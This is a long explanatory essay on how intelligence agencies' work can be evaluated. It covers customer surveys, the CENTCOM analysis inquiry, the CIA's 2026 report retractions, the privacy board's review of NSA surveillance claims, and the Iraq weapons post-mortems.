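The extremes are unlikely, but the 90% can be badly wrong without them. Suppose 150 of the recipients are satisfied and 24% of them reply, while only 8% of the 50 dissatisfied ones do. The agency will still get 36 satisfied replies and 4 dissatisfied ones, though the true figure is 75%. The 90% can also be too low. If dissatisfied recipients are three times as likely to reply as satisfied ones, the same 40 replies imply that about 96% of recipients are satisfied.

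ASIO's response rate is much better, at 39 of the 55 people who got the survey, or 71%. But even if all 39 reported at least a medium impact, the 16 who didn't respond could have pulled the true figure below the 90% target. The survey also goes only to frequent recipients of ASIO's advice, so it misses anyone who gave up on the advice and stopped asking for it.

The remedy that takes the least work is to follow up with a random sample of those who didn't reply. In the example, an evaluator could phone 32 of the 160 and keep trying until all 32 answer. If 16 are satisfied, then about half of the 160 probably are too, and the estimate for all 200 is (36 + 80) ÷ 200, or 58%. With a margin of error of about 13 points, the true figure probably lies between 45% and 71%, a range of 26 points instead of 80.

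### Satisfaction against accuracy

Even if every customer replied, some would be too polite to criticize the agency. A police chief who relies on an agency for warnings has a reason not to annoy it, and "somewhat satisfied" is an easy answer for someone being polite. I&A's 89% combines that answer with "very satisfied", so it doesn't distinguish customers who like the agency's work from those who are being polite. When an agency has only a few dozen main customers, its staff may also be able to guess who wrote an unsigned complaint.

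A more basic fault is that customers usually can't tell whether a report is accurate, because they rely on the agency for the answer. In February 2026, after the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement* (2026) defended a 2019 assessment that the Akrams, the father and son accused of the attack, did not adhere to violent extremism or intend to engage in it at that time. An official who read the assessment in 2019 could have said whether it was clear and prompt, but not whether it was right. The attack doesn't settle whether it was right either, because the assessment was about 2019. ASIO said that a Royal Commission would investigate and receive ASIO's full classified review, so the commissioner can check the assessment against the evidence, which a customer could not do.

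Customers may also approve of a report because they like the news in it. If someone had surveyed President Zelensky in January 2022, he would probably have given better marks to a service that told him not to worry than to those warning of an invasion. An agency judged by its satisfaction score could learn to tell customers what they want to hear.

Suppose half of an agency's 100 reports contain welcome news. Customers approve of 95% of the welcome reports and 60% of the unwelcome ones, regardless of accuracy, so the agency's approval rate is about 78%. If its managers then soften 25 of the unwelcome reports until they are welcome, approval rises to about 86%, though a quarter of the reports are now misleading.

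An evaluator can look for this by asking someone other than the customer to sort the reports into welcome and unwelcome news before the ratings come in. A gap as large as 95% to 60% would suggest that customers are partly rating whether they liked the news. The evaluator should then give the overall rate little weight and have graders closely check the sourcing of welcome reports.

When reports contain forecasts, the evaluator can also compare each customer rating with the forecast's Brier score once the outcome is known. Customers have to rate the reports before then, or outcome bias will make the two measures agree.

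### The case for asking anyway

Despite these faults, asking customers is still useful, because an agency's reasoning and accuracy don't show whether anyone uses its reports, and an accurate report that nobody uses has failed too. Suppose Agency A is right in 90% of its reports, but customers act on only one in ten. Agency B is right in 75%, and customers act on six in ten. If customers are as likely to act on a wrong report as an accurate one, then out of every 100 reports from each agency, they act on 9 accurate ones and 1 wrong one from A, and 45 accurate ones and 15 wrong ones from B. Which agency is better depends on how much harm the wrong reports do. An evaluator who had only the accuracy figures wouldn't know about this tradeoff.

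Customers can also tell evaluators things that a grader cannot learn from a report's text, such as whether it arrived before the meeting, whether they understood it, whether it told them anything new, and whether it changed what they did. In 2018–19, according to ASIO (2019), customers in the defence industry and elsewhere singled out a report on how hostile services use LinkedIn and similar sites to approach people whose jobs make them useful targets. They said it had directly influenced how they managed security risks, and a few organisations were considering limits on social media use on their networks.

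High satisfaction can also hide unmet demand. In the same year, customers praised ASIO's advice on espionage but wanted much more of it. A less candid agency could have reported only the praise, but ASIO rated its work on helping partners defend against espionage as "partially achieved" because it couldn't keep up with requests.

### Better questions

Many of the faults shrink when the evaluator asks about a specific decision instead of general satisfaction. Take the invented report that Norland was likely to blockade the port of Sela, which would cut off most of the city's grain. An interviewer might ask the minister responsible for food supplies:

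- When did you read the report, and when did you decide whether to buy extra grain?
- What did you expect Norland to do before you read it?
- What did you do differently because of it?
- What did you need to know that it left out?

These questions are harder to answer with vague politeness, and the interviewer can check some of the answers against dated papers. The answers still aren't fully reliable, because a minister may blame the report for a decision that turned out badly, or forget the report existed if the decision turned out well. Asking within a few weeks helps with both problems.

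Starting from decisions rather than reports is better still. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 recent decisions at random from a ministry's files and asks what intelligence the officials had at the time. For 12 decisions a relevant report arrived in time, for 5 it came too late, and for 3 the agency never wrote one. Feedback forms could have revealed at most the 5 late reports, because the 3 unwritten reports had no forms to fill in.

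Evaluators can also get past customers' politeness by making them choose between reports. If an agency produces ten regular reports, nearly every customer will say they are satisfied with all of them. Asking which two they would cancel to pay for something new makes them say which ones they value least.

It also matters who asks. GAO's auditors heard complaints that were missing from the responses to I&A's forms, probably in part because the customers were not talking to I&A. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) has an independent company run its yearly survey, and respondents can choose to keep their identities from the department, according to its *Corporate Plan 2025–26*. PM&C helps to design the questions, though, so it keeps some control over what it hears. An intelligence agency would need interviewers with security clearances, and they should report how many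 people they approached and how many answered alongside every percentage.

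## Inspections and independent reviews

Customers see only the finished report, so they can't tell whether a manager softened it. To find out, someone has to read the drafts and question the people who wrote and edited them. Several official bodies in the United States can do some of this, but their powers differ a lot.

### What each body can do

| Body | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can publish |
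| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector general | Nearly all of the agency's records, though the head of the CIA or the Pentagon can block an inquiry on security grounds and must then tell Congress | Files from the agency and, by subpoena, documents from outsiders | A classified report, and often a public version without the secrets |
| GAO, the auditor for Congress | Most agencies' records, but much less on intelligence | Records, though it can't sue for those on foreign intelligence | Public reports, after the agency has checked them for secrets |
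| Congressional intelligence committees | What the agencies report to them, which by law should keep them fully informed | Witnesses and documents, by subpoena | Hearings and reports, usually after the same check |
| President's Intelligence Advisory Board | What it needs for its work, under a 2008 executive order | Cooperation from agencies, but it has no subpoena | Nothing without the president, to whom it reports |

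None of these bodies can rewrite an agency's analysis. Inspectors general and GAO make recommendations, as GAO did after its audit of Homeland Security's feedback forms. Committees can also threaten an agency's budget, and the board can persuade a president to act.

### How an inspection runs

Most inspections go through roughly the same steps.

1. Inspectors start from a complaint or from their own work plan, and turn it into questions that evidence could answer. "Is the analysis biased?" is too vague. "Did editors make the drafts more optimistic?" is much better.
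2. They copy the emails, drafts and finished reports before anyone can delete them.
3. They choose what to read. They need the examples that the complainants named, and also a random sample, because complainants naturally pick the worst cases.
4. They interview the complainants, the people the complainants named, and the people accused.
5. They show the accused a draft of the findings, so that they can correct errors of fact.
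6. They send the full report to the agency and to Congress, and publish what they can.
7. They check later whether the agency did what it promised.

Inspectors who work from a plan can start without a complaint. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Forces-Afghanistan Intelligence Training for Afghan Ministry of Defense Forces* (2016) followed quality standards that a council of inspectors general had published four years earlier. For the last step, following up on recommendations, the same office uses two labels defined in its *Evaluation of the DoD Process for Allocating Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Capability* (2017). A recommendation is "resolved" once managers agree to act on it or propose another remedy, even if nothing has changed yet, and "closed" only when inspectors have verified the change.

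### The Central Command inquiry

US Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and in August the command began bombing the group in support of Iraqi forces. Operations staff usually report on friendly forces, but in this campaign the command's intelligence staff had to report on the Iraqi forces as well as the enemy, so analysts were in effect evaluating a campaign that their own commander was running.

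On 28 May 2015 a member of the intelligence staff complained to the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general, alleging that senior managers were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were performing well and Islamic State was struggling. A second complainant made similar charges. The Pentagon's inspector general opened a full investigation that September and published the results in its *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017).

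More than 30 staff worked on the case. They interviewed 120 witnesses under oath, including 28 of the 29 people the complainants had named. They searched over 17 million files and reviewed the 425,000 that matched their search terms. Fine, then acting inspector general, told Congress that the investigation was one of the most extensive in the office's history (*Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation on Allegations*, 2017).

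Many analysts told the inspectors that managers demanded more proof for bad news than for good news. Other witnesses said that the managers were fixing poorly written drafts, and that some analysts were too attached to their own prose. The inspectors found that some edits had softened the wording. An editor had changed "flee" to "leave", and another edit turned the Iraqi forces' "slow progress" into "deliberate progress". But the inspectors found no written list of banned words, and some supposedly banned words had appeared in finished reports.

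Examples like these can't show whether the editing leaned one way overall, so the inspectors also randomly sampled 140 of the 1,301 reports of four relevant kinds that Central Command had issued between May 2014 and September 2015. They found 3,442 draft versions of the sampled reports and could compare the first draft with the final one for 137 reports, of which 70 had no substantive changes. The table sorts the changes that affected tone by whether they made the war look better or worse for the American side.

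| Change between first draft and final version | Rosier | Gloomier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall tone of a report on Islamic State | 5 | 9 |
| Overall tone of a report on Iraqi forces | 8 | 6 |
| Single edits about Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Single edits about Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |

Only the third row looks like what the complainants described. The inspectors judged that its 30–15 split could be due to chance, but that the 9–5 split in the first row, which goes against the allegation, was statistically significant. A simple check gives the opposite result. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 30–15 would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9–5 about 42% of the time. The inspectors' test also allowed for the mix of report types, and several edits often came from the same report. These factors may explain the difference,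 but readers can't check because the published tables don't show which kinds of report the changes came from.

The comparison also had limits. For 31 of the 32 reports in which an edit changed the tone, the inspectors couldn't find out why, and for 23 they couldn't tell at what level the edit was made. They didn't count entirely new paragraphs, because these might have contained fresh news. Most importantly, comparing drafts can't detect what analysts never wrote. The inspectors believed that some analysts had begun to censor their own work because they thought their managers wouldn't accept it uncensored.

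The inspectors also asked intelligence officials elsewhere for their impressions. Some saw no difference between Central Command's reports and their own, while others found the command's somewhat more optimistic. None thought that anyone had deliberately distorted the reports, but none had compared the two sets systematically.

The inspectors concluded that nobody had falsified intelligence, distorted it intentionally or systematically, or committed misconduct. They were much more critical of the management. Almost half of the analysts who gave an opinion thought someone was skewing the intelligence. Editors often worked at night, after the author had gone home, and seldom explained their changes. The report made 28 recommendations for better management, and a 29th that senior leaders review the performance of the people involved. Garamone reports in *DoD Investigation Clears Central Command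 Intelligence Leaders* that General Joseph Votel, the command's new head, said it was acting on the recommendations.

The evidence supports the finding on intent better than the finding on distortion. If analysts hold back bad news because they expect a manager to reject it, customers get a more optimistic picture even though nobody meant to mislead them.

### Why a House task force disagreed

Six months earlier, three Republican members of the House had reached a harsher conclusion. The House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016) found that the command's reports were consistently more optimistic than other agencies' reports and typically more optimistic than events warranted.

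The task force had much less evidence than the inspectors. It interviewed five analysts, three senior leaders and two other staff for nearly 25 hours in total, and spoke to the original complainant by phone. Four more analysts declined to talk. The Defense Department insisted on having its own officials in the room, and handed over only some of the reports the task force requested.

But the task force, unlike the inspectors, compared finished reports on four campaigns against Islamic State with what other agencies had written. This can detect a slant already present in the first draft. The inspectors' method was better for finding out what editors did, while the task force's was better for establishing what customers received. Both conclusions could be right if managers acted in good faith but the reports were still too optimistic.

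The task force also relied on ODNI's 2015 survey of analysts. Of the 125 analysts and managers at Central Command who replied, 40% said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The inspector general gives 45 out of 119, or 38%, for the same survey. Respondents left 71 written comments, 32 of which directly alleged distortion to fit a positive story.

People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, but this should be true at every command. Ali (2016), in *U.S. Mideast intelligence analysts fear superiors distorting findings*, reported for Reuters that Central Command's staff had far less confidence in their superiors than staff at the other eight military commands. That gap is better evidence than the 40% alone. It shows that something was wrong at the command, but an analyst who sees an unexplained edit can easily mistake a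 manager's clumsy correction for a cover-up.

The claim that the reports were more optimistic than events warranted is weaker. The task force judged four campaigns after it knew how they had gone, and it had received only some of the relevant reports. A fairer test would have compiled the forecasts that Central Command and the other agencies made on the same questions, and scored both sets. Neither inquiry did this, so nobody has shown publicly whether the optimism made the command's forecasts worse.

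### The CIA's 2026 retractions

The Central Command inquiry looked for political pressure on analysis. A review can also be used to apply such pressure, and critics say this happened at the CIA in February 2026.

On 20 February the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 finished reports retracted or substantially revised. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by the deputy director reached the same conclusion. The board looked at about 300 reports, and the agency retracted 17 and revised two, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026).

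Nobody outside seems to know how the board chose the 300 reports. Even The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs Compromised by Leftist Activism* (2026), which welcomed the retractions, called this unclear. If the board chose at random, 19 out of 300 would suggest that roughly 4% to 10% of the agency's reports had similar faults. But the figure can't be used to estimate faults in the rest of the agency's work if the board searched for reports on subjects the administration disliked.

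The CIA released redacted versions of three reports.

| Subject | Date | President at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa | January 2015 | Obama |
| Contraceptive shortages during the pandemic and their effect on economic development | July 2020 | Trump |
| Women who recruit for violent white extremist movements | October 2021 | Biden |

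The other 16 remain unidentified. According to Fox News, an anonymous official told The New York Times that most of them dealt with diversity, equity and inclusion. New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"* cites a Washington Post report that the agency would delete the retracted reports from its databases. Deleting them would make it harder for a later reviewer to check the decision.

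The CIA said it retracted the reports because they fell short of tradecraft standards and weren't independent of political considerations. In its statement, the agency didn't identify which standard any passage broke. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised Ratcliffe for correcting the record and said earlier administrations had mixed intelligence and politics far too often, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). Cotton also complained, in remarks Lyngaas quotes, that he had been sending such reports back for years because they contained no intelligence. This objection needs a separate answer, because a report can be free of bias and still waste a customer's time.

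Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that intelligence professionals, not a politically appointed board, should decide whether analysis is sound (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Stabile (2026) points out in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* that the board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who became known for disputing the agencies' findings on Russian interference. The internal review offers limited reassurance, since the deputy director who led it is also a presidential appointee.

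Warner's objection doesn't show that the board was wrong about the reports, which someone would have to read to judge. Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the President's Daily Brief, read the released ones for The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. He found clear judgements, cited sources and no policy recommendations. The Federalist's reporter claims that the 2015 report advocated new academic programmes at universities in the region, which would be a fault because US analysts aren't supposed to recommend policy. Readers can settle this disagreement by checking the redacted text, but neither they nor O'Neill can check the 16 reports that the CIA withheld.

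Stabile, a researcher on extremism, defends as accurate the 2021 report's judgment that women were taking on newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber, a woman who had recruited and produced propaganda for a white supremacist network, to 30 years in prison. One case is weak evidence of a trend, but Stabile also cites European Commission research. He defends the choice of subject more convincingly, noting that the first Trump administration's own counterterrorism strategy had named two of the groups that the report covers.

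Other former officials told reporters that the three papers simply reflected the priorities of earlier presidents. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because although analysts should answer their customers' questions, an agency that always follows the president's interests could produce a lopsided body of work even if every report is sound. A reviewer who graded reports one at a time would miss this, and would have to look at which questions the agency took up and which it ignored.

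Even an impartial board would have failed some sound reports by mistake, since graders often disagree. A reviewer who wrongly fails one sound report in 20 will fail about 15 out of 300 sound reports. The internal review could have caught such mistakes, but its members apparently knew which reports the board had failed. A better check would have mixed the 19 failed reports with ones that had passed and given them all to reviewers who didn't know which were which.

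### The 2025 review of the election assessment

Ratcliffe had ordered another review a year earlier, of the agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump. This time CIA career staff did the work, and Ratcliffe declassified the result. According to the CIA (2025), they found that the drafters had too little time, that analysts had uneven access to sensitive material, that agency heads were too involved, and that the National Intelligence Council, which normally coordinates such assessments, had been sidelined.

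Some of the agency's critics accept these findings. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under both Biden and Trump, says in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that the review identified real problems. One was the decision to include the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over senior analysts' objections. But the review did not overturn the conclusion that Russia had interfered, and O'Neill notes that it even credited the assessment with strong tradecraft. Ratcliffe publicly described the assessment much more harshly than the review had, and the FBI later interviewed John Brennan, who had led the CIA when the assessment was written.

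This review is more credible than the 2026 one, although its writers worked for the director who ordered it. They named specific faults, and anyone can compare the review with what the director said about it. Its main weakness is that it covered a single assessment, which the president had disputed for years. Almost any urgent assessment would show some of the same faults, so it's hard to know whether this one was unusual without comparing it to others.

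Both reviews may also change what analysts write next. Curlee argues that punishing people for old judgements teaches the rest to stay silent. An inspector would find that silence harder to detect than crude interference. Curlee describes a general in Baghdad in 2005 who sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks an hour before he was due to speak to the president. Comparing drafts would have revealed the deletion, but it would not reveal that an analyst had decided, after February 2026, to avoid a subject.

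### What makes a review credible

These four reviews suggest that a credible review should have reviewers who are hard to dismiss, full access, a rule fixed in advance for choosing reports, and a published method.

| Review | Who could remove the reviewers | What they could see | How they chose reports | What the public can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House task force, 2016 | The House, but not the president | Part of what they requested | Four campaigns | A short report of the findings |
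| Pentagon inspector general, 2017 | The president | 17 million files, including drafts | Random sample, plus the complainants' examples | A 190-page report with the sampling method |
| CIA career staff, 2025 | The CIA director | The agency's own files | One assessment, which the director picked | The declassified review |
| Advisory board, 2026 | The president | Hundreds of finished reports | No published rule | A statement and three redacted reports |

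The rule for choosing reports matters because a review can mislead even if all its findings are true. Suppose 10% of an agency's reports have a serious fault, whether or not the president welcomes them. A board that examines 300 unwelcome reports and no welcome ones will find about 30 faulty reports. The public will think the agency is biased against the president, although 300 welcome reports would have had about 30 more. Setting a neutral rule in advance prevents this. It also helps to have an outsider approve the rule. According to Fine, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies declined to join the Central Command inquiry but reviewed the plan and agreed with the method.

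Publishing the method lets outsiders find problems like the odd significance tests in that inquiry, and a sampling rule and a marking scheme reveal almost nothing about sources. Curlee proposes something similar for retractions. Congress would require a written reason for each one, a copy for the intelligence committees, and a record of any dissent. Under those rules, the committees could have checked all 19 of the CIA's decisions, even if the public saw only three reports.

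Tenure is the condition that has weakened most. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. US law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. He gave no notice, and the emails to the inspectors cited only "changing priorities". In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. He has since filled several posts with his own choices.

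The dismissals changed what inspectors general can expect after an unwelcome finding, though not what they may read or publish. In July 2026 Curlee still recommended giving ODNI's ombuds the protections of an inspector general, including removal only with advance written notice. This would be an improvement because the ombuds now reports up a chain of command that may be the source of the pressure, but without a remedy, the notice period would protect an official for at most 30 days.

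Britain divides these powers differently. Its Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. Parliament appoints them, but the prime minister nominates the candidates, can have passages removed from the committee's reports, and can affect when the reports are published. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

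Australia separates the review of conduct from the review of performance. Its Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can compel testimony and enter an agency's premises, but mainly examines whether the agencies act lawfully and properly. The Office of National Intelligence, itself an intelligence agency, evaluates how well they perform. Every several years the government also appoints outsiders to examine all of the agencies together. The latest reviewers, Heather Smith and Richard Maude, published an unclassified version of their report in March 2025. Maude had once run the agency that became the Office of National Intelligence, so he knew what to examine, but he was also reviewing an institution he had helped to build.

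## Checking claimed successes and investigating failures

Outsiders usually can't check an agency's claim that it stopped an attack, because the evidence is secret, but reviewers with security clearances can. In 2013 and 2014 a small US board checked a claim that the president, members of Congress and several news organisations had repeated.

### The claim about 54 plots

In June 2013 the Guardian began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, which revealed two surveillance programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers called each other and when, but not what anyone said. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA collected the contents of emails and calls by targeting particular foreigners abroad.

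On 18 June the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the two programmes had provided leads that helped prevent "over 50 potential terrorist events". A week later he put the figure at 54, and said the programmes had contributed to the agency's understanding and, in many cases, helped disrupt plots. ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how these qualifications disappeared. A slide for one of Alexander's own talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". One congressman credited the phone records alone with interrupting 54 plots inside the United States.

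Of the 54 cases, 42 were plots and 12 involved material support for terrorism, such as sending money. Even the House Intelligence Committee's *54 Attacks in 20 Countries Thwarted By NSA Collection* placed only 13 in the United States, with 25 in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa. When Senator Patrick Leahy questioned him in October, Alexander agreed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had a link to the United States. Journalists couldn't investigate much further because the full list was classified and the NSA had publicly identified only four of the cases.

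### How the privacy board tested it

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency with five members, no more than three of them from the same party. A week after the first leak, 13 senators asked it to investigate. Its members received classified briefings from the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, read classified files, and watched a demonstration of the phone records system. The board let the agencies check its draft account of the facts for errors, but not its conclusions. It had only two permanent staff at the time, so this kind of check doesn't need a large organisation.

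Only 12 of the 54 cases involved phone records. For each one, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked what the records had accomplished and whether investigators could have got similar results by requesting a particular suspect's records. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sorts the cases by the kind of value the records provided, counting some cases more than once.

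| Kind of value | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping the FBI to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Any details they provided nearly always matched what the FBI had already learned in other ways.

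Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009 was one of the cases officials cited most often. The NSA intercepted emails in which he asked an al-Qaeda courier how to mix explosives. The FBI identified him and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he realised agents were watching him and gave up the plan. The only concrete result from the phone records was a previously unknown number for an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already knew about. Medunjanin remained free until January 2010, so the FBI seems to have gained nothing from being able to search the records instantly.

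The strongest case was Basaaly Moalin's. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between a number it was tracking in Somalia and one in San Diego. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had once investigated and dropped. A jury later convicted him and three other men of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab, of which Moalin contributed $8,500. The board conceded that ordinary methods might have been slower or less likely to find the link, but it thought the FBI might well have noticed the number without the NSA, because the number had already come up in several open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had read the classified record found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at Moalin's trial. The judges added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, the classified record did not support it.

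Researchers without access came to a similar view. New America, a think tank, built a database of 225 people in terrorism cases and concluded that the phone records had "no discernible impact" on preventing attacks. In some cases, though, its researchers couldn't tell whether a surveillance warrant started the investigation or came later, which reviewers who can read the case files can usually determine.

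### The two dissents

The board voted 3–2 to recommend ending the phone records programme. The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the majority mainly about the law, but also about how useful the programme was.

Brand argued that the programme might not show its full value until the next large plot, when analysts would need years of records immediately. She also valued the cases in which the records had ruled out a US link. She told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing (*The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2015) that a government that knows there is no domestic threat may not have to ground every aircraft in the country. Cook thought the majority had focused too much on thwarted attacks and too little on the value of confirming other intelligence. But she agreed that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as designed,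 justified its risks to privacy.

Brand's point about waiting has some statistical support. A programme that foils one plot every five years on average has about a one-in-four chance of foiling none in seven years, the length of time this one had run under court orders. The majority replied that the programme had given no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Those three misses aren't conclusive either, since a tool that detects half of all plots would miss three in a row one time in eight.

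The majority had better evidence that other methods would have worked. Officials had argued that the phone records could have helped to prevent the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and one of the future hijackers, without knowing he was in San Diego. The NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies which customers had been in contact with it. The CIA also knew the man had a US visa but didn't tell the FBI.

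### A different verdict on Section 702

In July 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published much more favourable findings on the other programme. Most of the cases it reviewed came from the same list of 54. In about 30 of them, information from Section 702 first identified unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 it supported an existing investigation. By the board's rough count, the cases led to well over a hundred arrests. About 40 of the cases involved only foreign plots and suspects.

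Section 702 surveillance contributed far more to the Zazi case than the other programme did. The NSA found Zazi's emails because it was monitoring the courier's address under Section 702. The emails were the first warning of the plot, and the board thought that the bombing might have succeeded without them. The other programme produced a phone number for a man the FBI already knew. Because officials added the two programmes' cases together, the public could not tell these contributions apart.

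The board's second test was also easier to pass. The board admitted that the government could have monitored the same foreigners with an ordinary court order in some cases. It said such orders often take weeks and require work that limits how many people the government can target, but it did not estimate in how many of the 30 cases this would have mattered. Outsiders can't work it out because most of the cases remain classified. Even if other methods would have worked in two-thirds of them, ten cases would remain, compared with at most one for the phone records.

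### A checklist for a claimed success

The board's method amounts to four questions that a cleared reviewer can ask about almost any secret success. The table applies them to each programme's contribution in Zazi's case.

| Question | What the reviewer reads | Phone records | Section 702 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did investigators know without the programme? | Case files dated before its first report | Who Zazi and Medunjanin were | Apparently nothing about the plot |
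| Was the information new? | Other agencies' files on the same people | One phone number was | Yes |
| Did it change what anyone did? | Surveillance requests, orders and logs | At most, it increased the FBI's interest in Medunjanin | Yes, the FBI identified and followed Zazi |
| Would another source have served? | Estimates from investigators outside the programme | Probably | Possibly, but more slowly |

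The first two questions need dated documents, because people who ran a programme may sincerely remember its report as the start of an investigation when it arrived a week after the investigation began. The last question is the hardest because the answer is always partly a guess, so a reviewer should give it as a probability. If an agency lists ten successes, and each had a 90% chance of being achieved with other sources alone, the programme added about one success.

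A reviewer also has to check how serious the threat was. Officials said surveillance had helped uncover a plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. According to ProPublica, prosecutors charged no one with planning the attack, and a contact in Yemen had torn up the group's short report on the target. The board wrote in January 2014 that courts had convicted the men for their roles in the plot. In July it wrote, more accurately, that they had pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda and that the plot had been abandoned at an early stage. So even reviewers with access should compare an agency's account with the court records.

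The agencies had compiled the list of 54 themselves, presumably from their best cases. This makes the poor result for phone records more convincing, since the cases left off the list were probably weaker. For the same reason, the good result for Section 702 is weak evidence of its typical performance. In its July report, the board recommended that the government develop a proper method for assessing how well counterterrorism programmes work. Both dissenters had asked for something similar in January.

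### What access allowed the Iraq inquiries

Inquiries into failures, often called post-mortems, need the same kind of access. After invading Iraq and finding no stockpiles of banned weapons, Britain and the United States each appointed a panel to investigate why their agencies had been wrong.

Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, chaired the five-member British panel. The government appointed it on 3 February 2004 and wanted a report before Parliament's summer break (Butler, 2004, *Opening Statement by the Chairman*). Its task included comparing the pre-war intelligence with what investigators later found in Iraq (Stinson, 2004, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*). Few post-mortems have such good evidence, because governments rarely occupy the country they misjudged.

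The panel could check the secret sources one by one. Of MI6's main human sources on Iraq, one had mixed first-hand reporting with hearsay, and another had passed on important claims from a sub-source whose reports were open to doubt. MI6 had withdrawn a third source's reports altogether. Two others still seemed reliable, and their reports had been less alarming than the rest. Cordon (2004) reported for the Press Association, in *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'*, that claims that Iraq had recently produced biological agents also had to be dropped. A grader with only the finished assessments could have noticed that the sourcing was thin, but could not have identified which sources were wrong.

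Butler's panel also compared the secret assessments with the dossier the government published in September 2002 to make its case. The dossier left out the intelligence committee's warnings about how limited the evidence was, so readers may have thought the evidence was firmer than it was, according to RFE/RL (2004). According to the Acronym Institute's summary, the panel found no deliberate distortion by politicians and called the blame collective. Tony Blair accepted the conclusions in full and told Parliament that the report disclosed some of the intelligence for the first time (Hansard, 2004).

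The American panel, led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It also traced how some of the errors spread. The Defense Department's human intelligence service had sent out almost a hundred reports from Curve Ball, the informant on mobile weapons plants, without checking whether he was credible. In May 2002 the same service issued a notice that another source was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his reports, and analysts kept using them.

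The commission also read some of the president's daily intelligence briefs. It found them more alarmist than the longer estimate of October 2002, and thought that repeated headlines had made a few sources look like many. Customers didn't know how few sources there were, so they couldn't have told investigators this. But the president hadn't authorised the commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so even with access to the files, it couldn't settle whether they had misrepresented it.

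### Why some failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that even a well-run agency will sometimes fail. Post-mortems can suggest otherwise because they usually end with a list of reforms. In his account, the people who collect intelligence are seldom the main cause of the famous failures. Analysts are at fault more often, and decision-makers who ignore or misread what they receive are at fault most often.

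Betts thought that better procedures could help only a little, because the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous and most remedies create new problems. Analysts who always assume the worst will miss fewer attacks, but they will also prompt expensive or provocative responses to threats that don't exist, and their customers will stop listening. An agency can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but people learn to ignore the advocate if the practice becomes routine, and if they take the advocate seriously every time, they will sometimes abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one.

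Betts is right that an agency can't aim for zero failures, but managers could use his argument to excuse any failure. To guard against this, an evaluator can check whether the agency fails more often than its own stated probabilities imply. The evaluator can also separate errors that no one could have prevented without better information from those that someone could have prevented at the time. Nobody outside Saddam Hussein's circle could easily have learned what he intended, but the American service could have recalled the fabricator's reports on the day it issued the notice.

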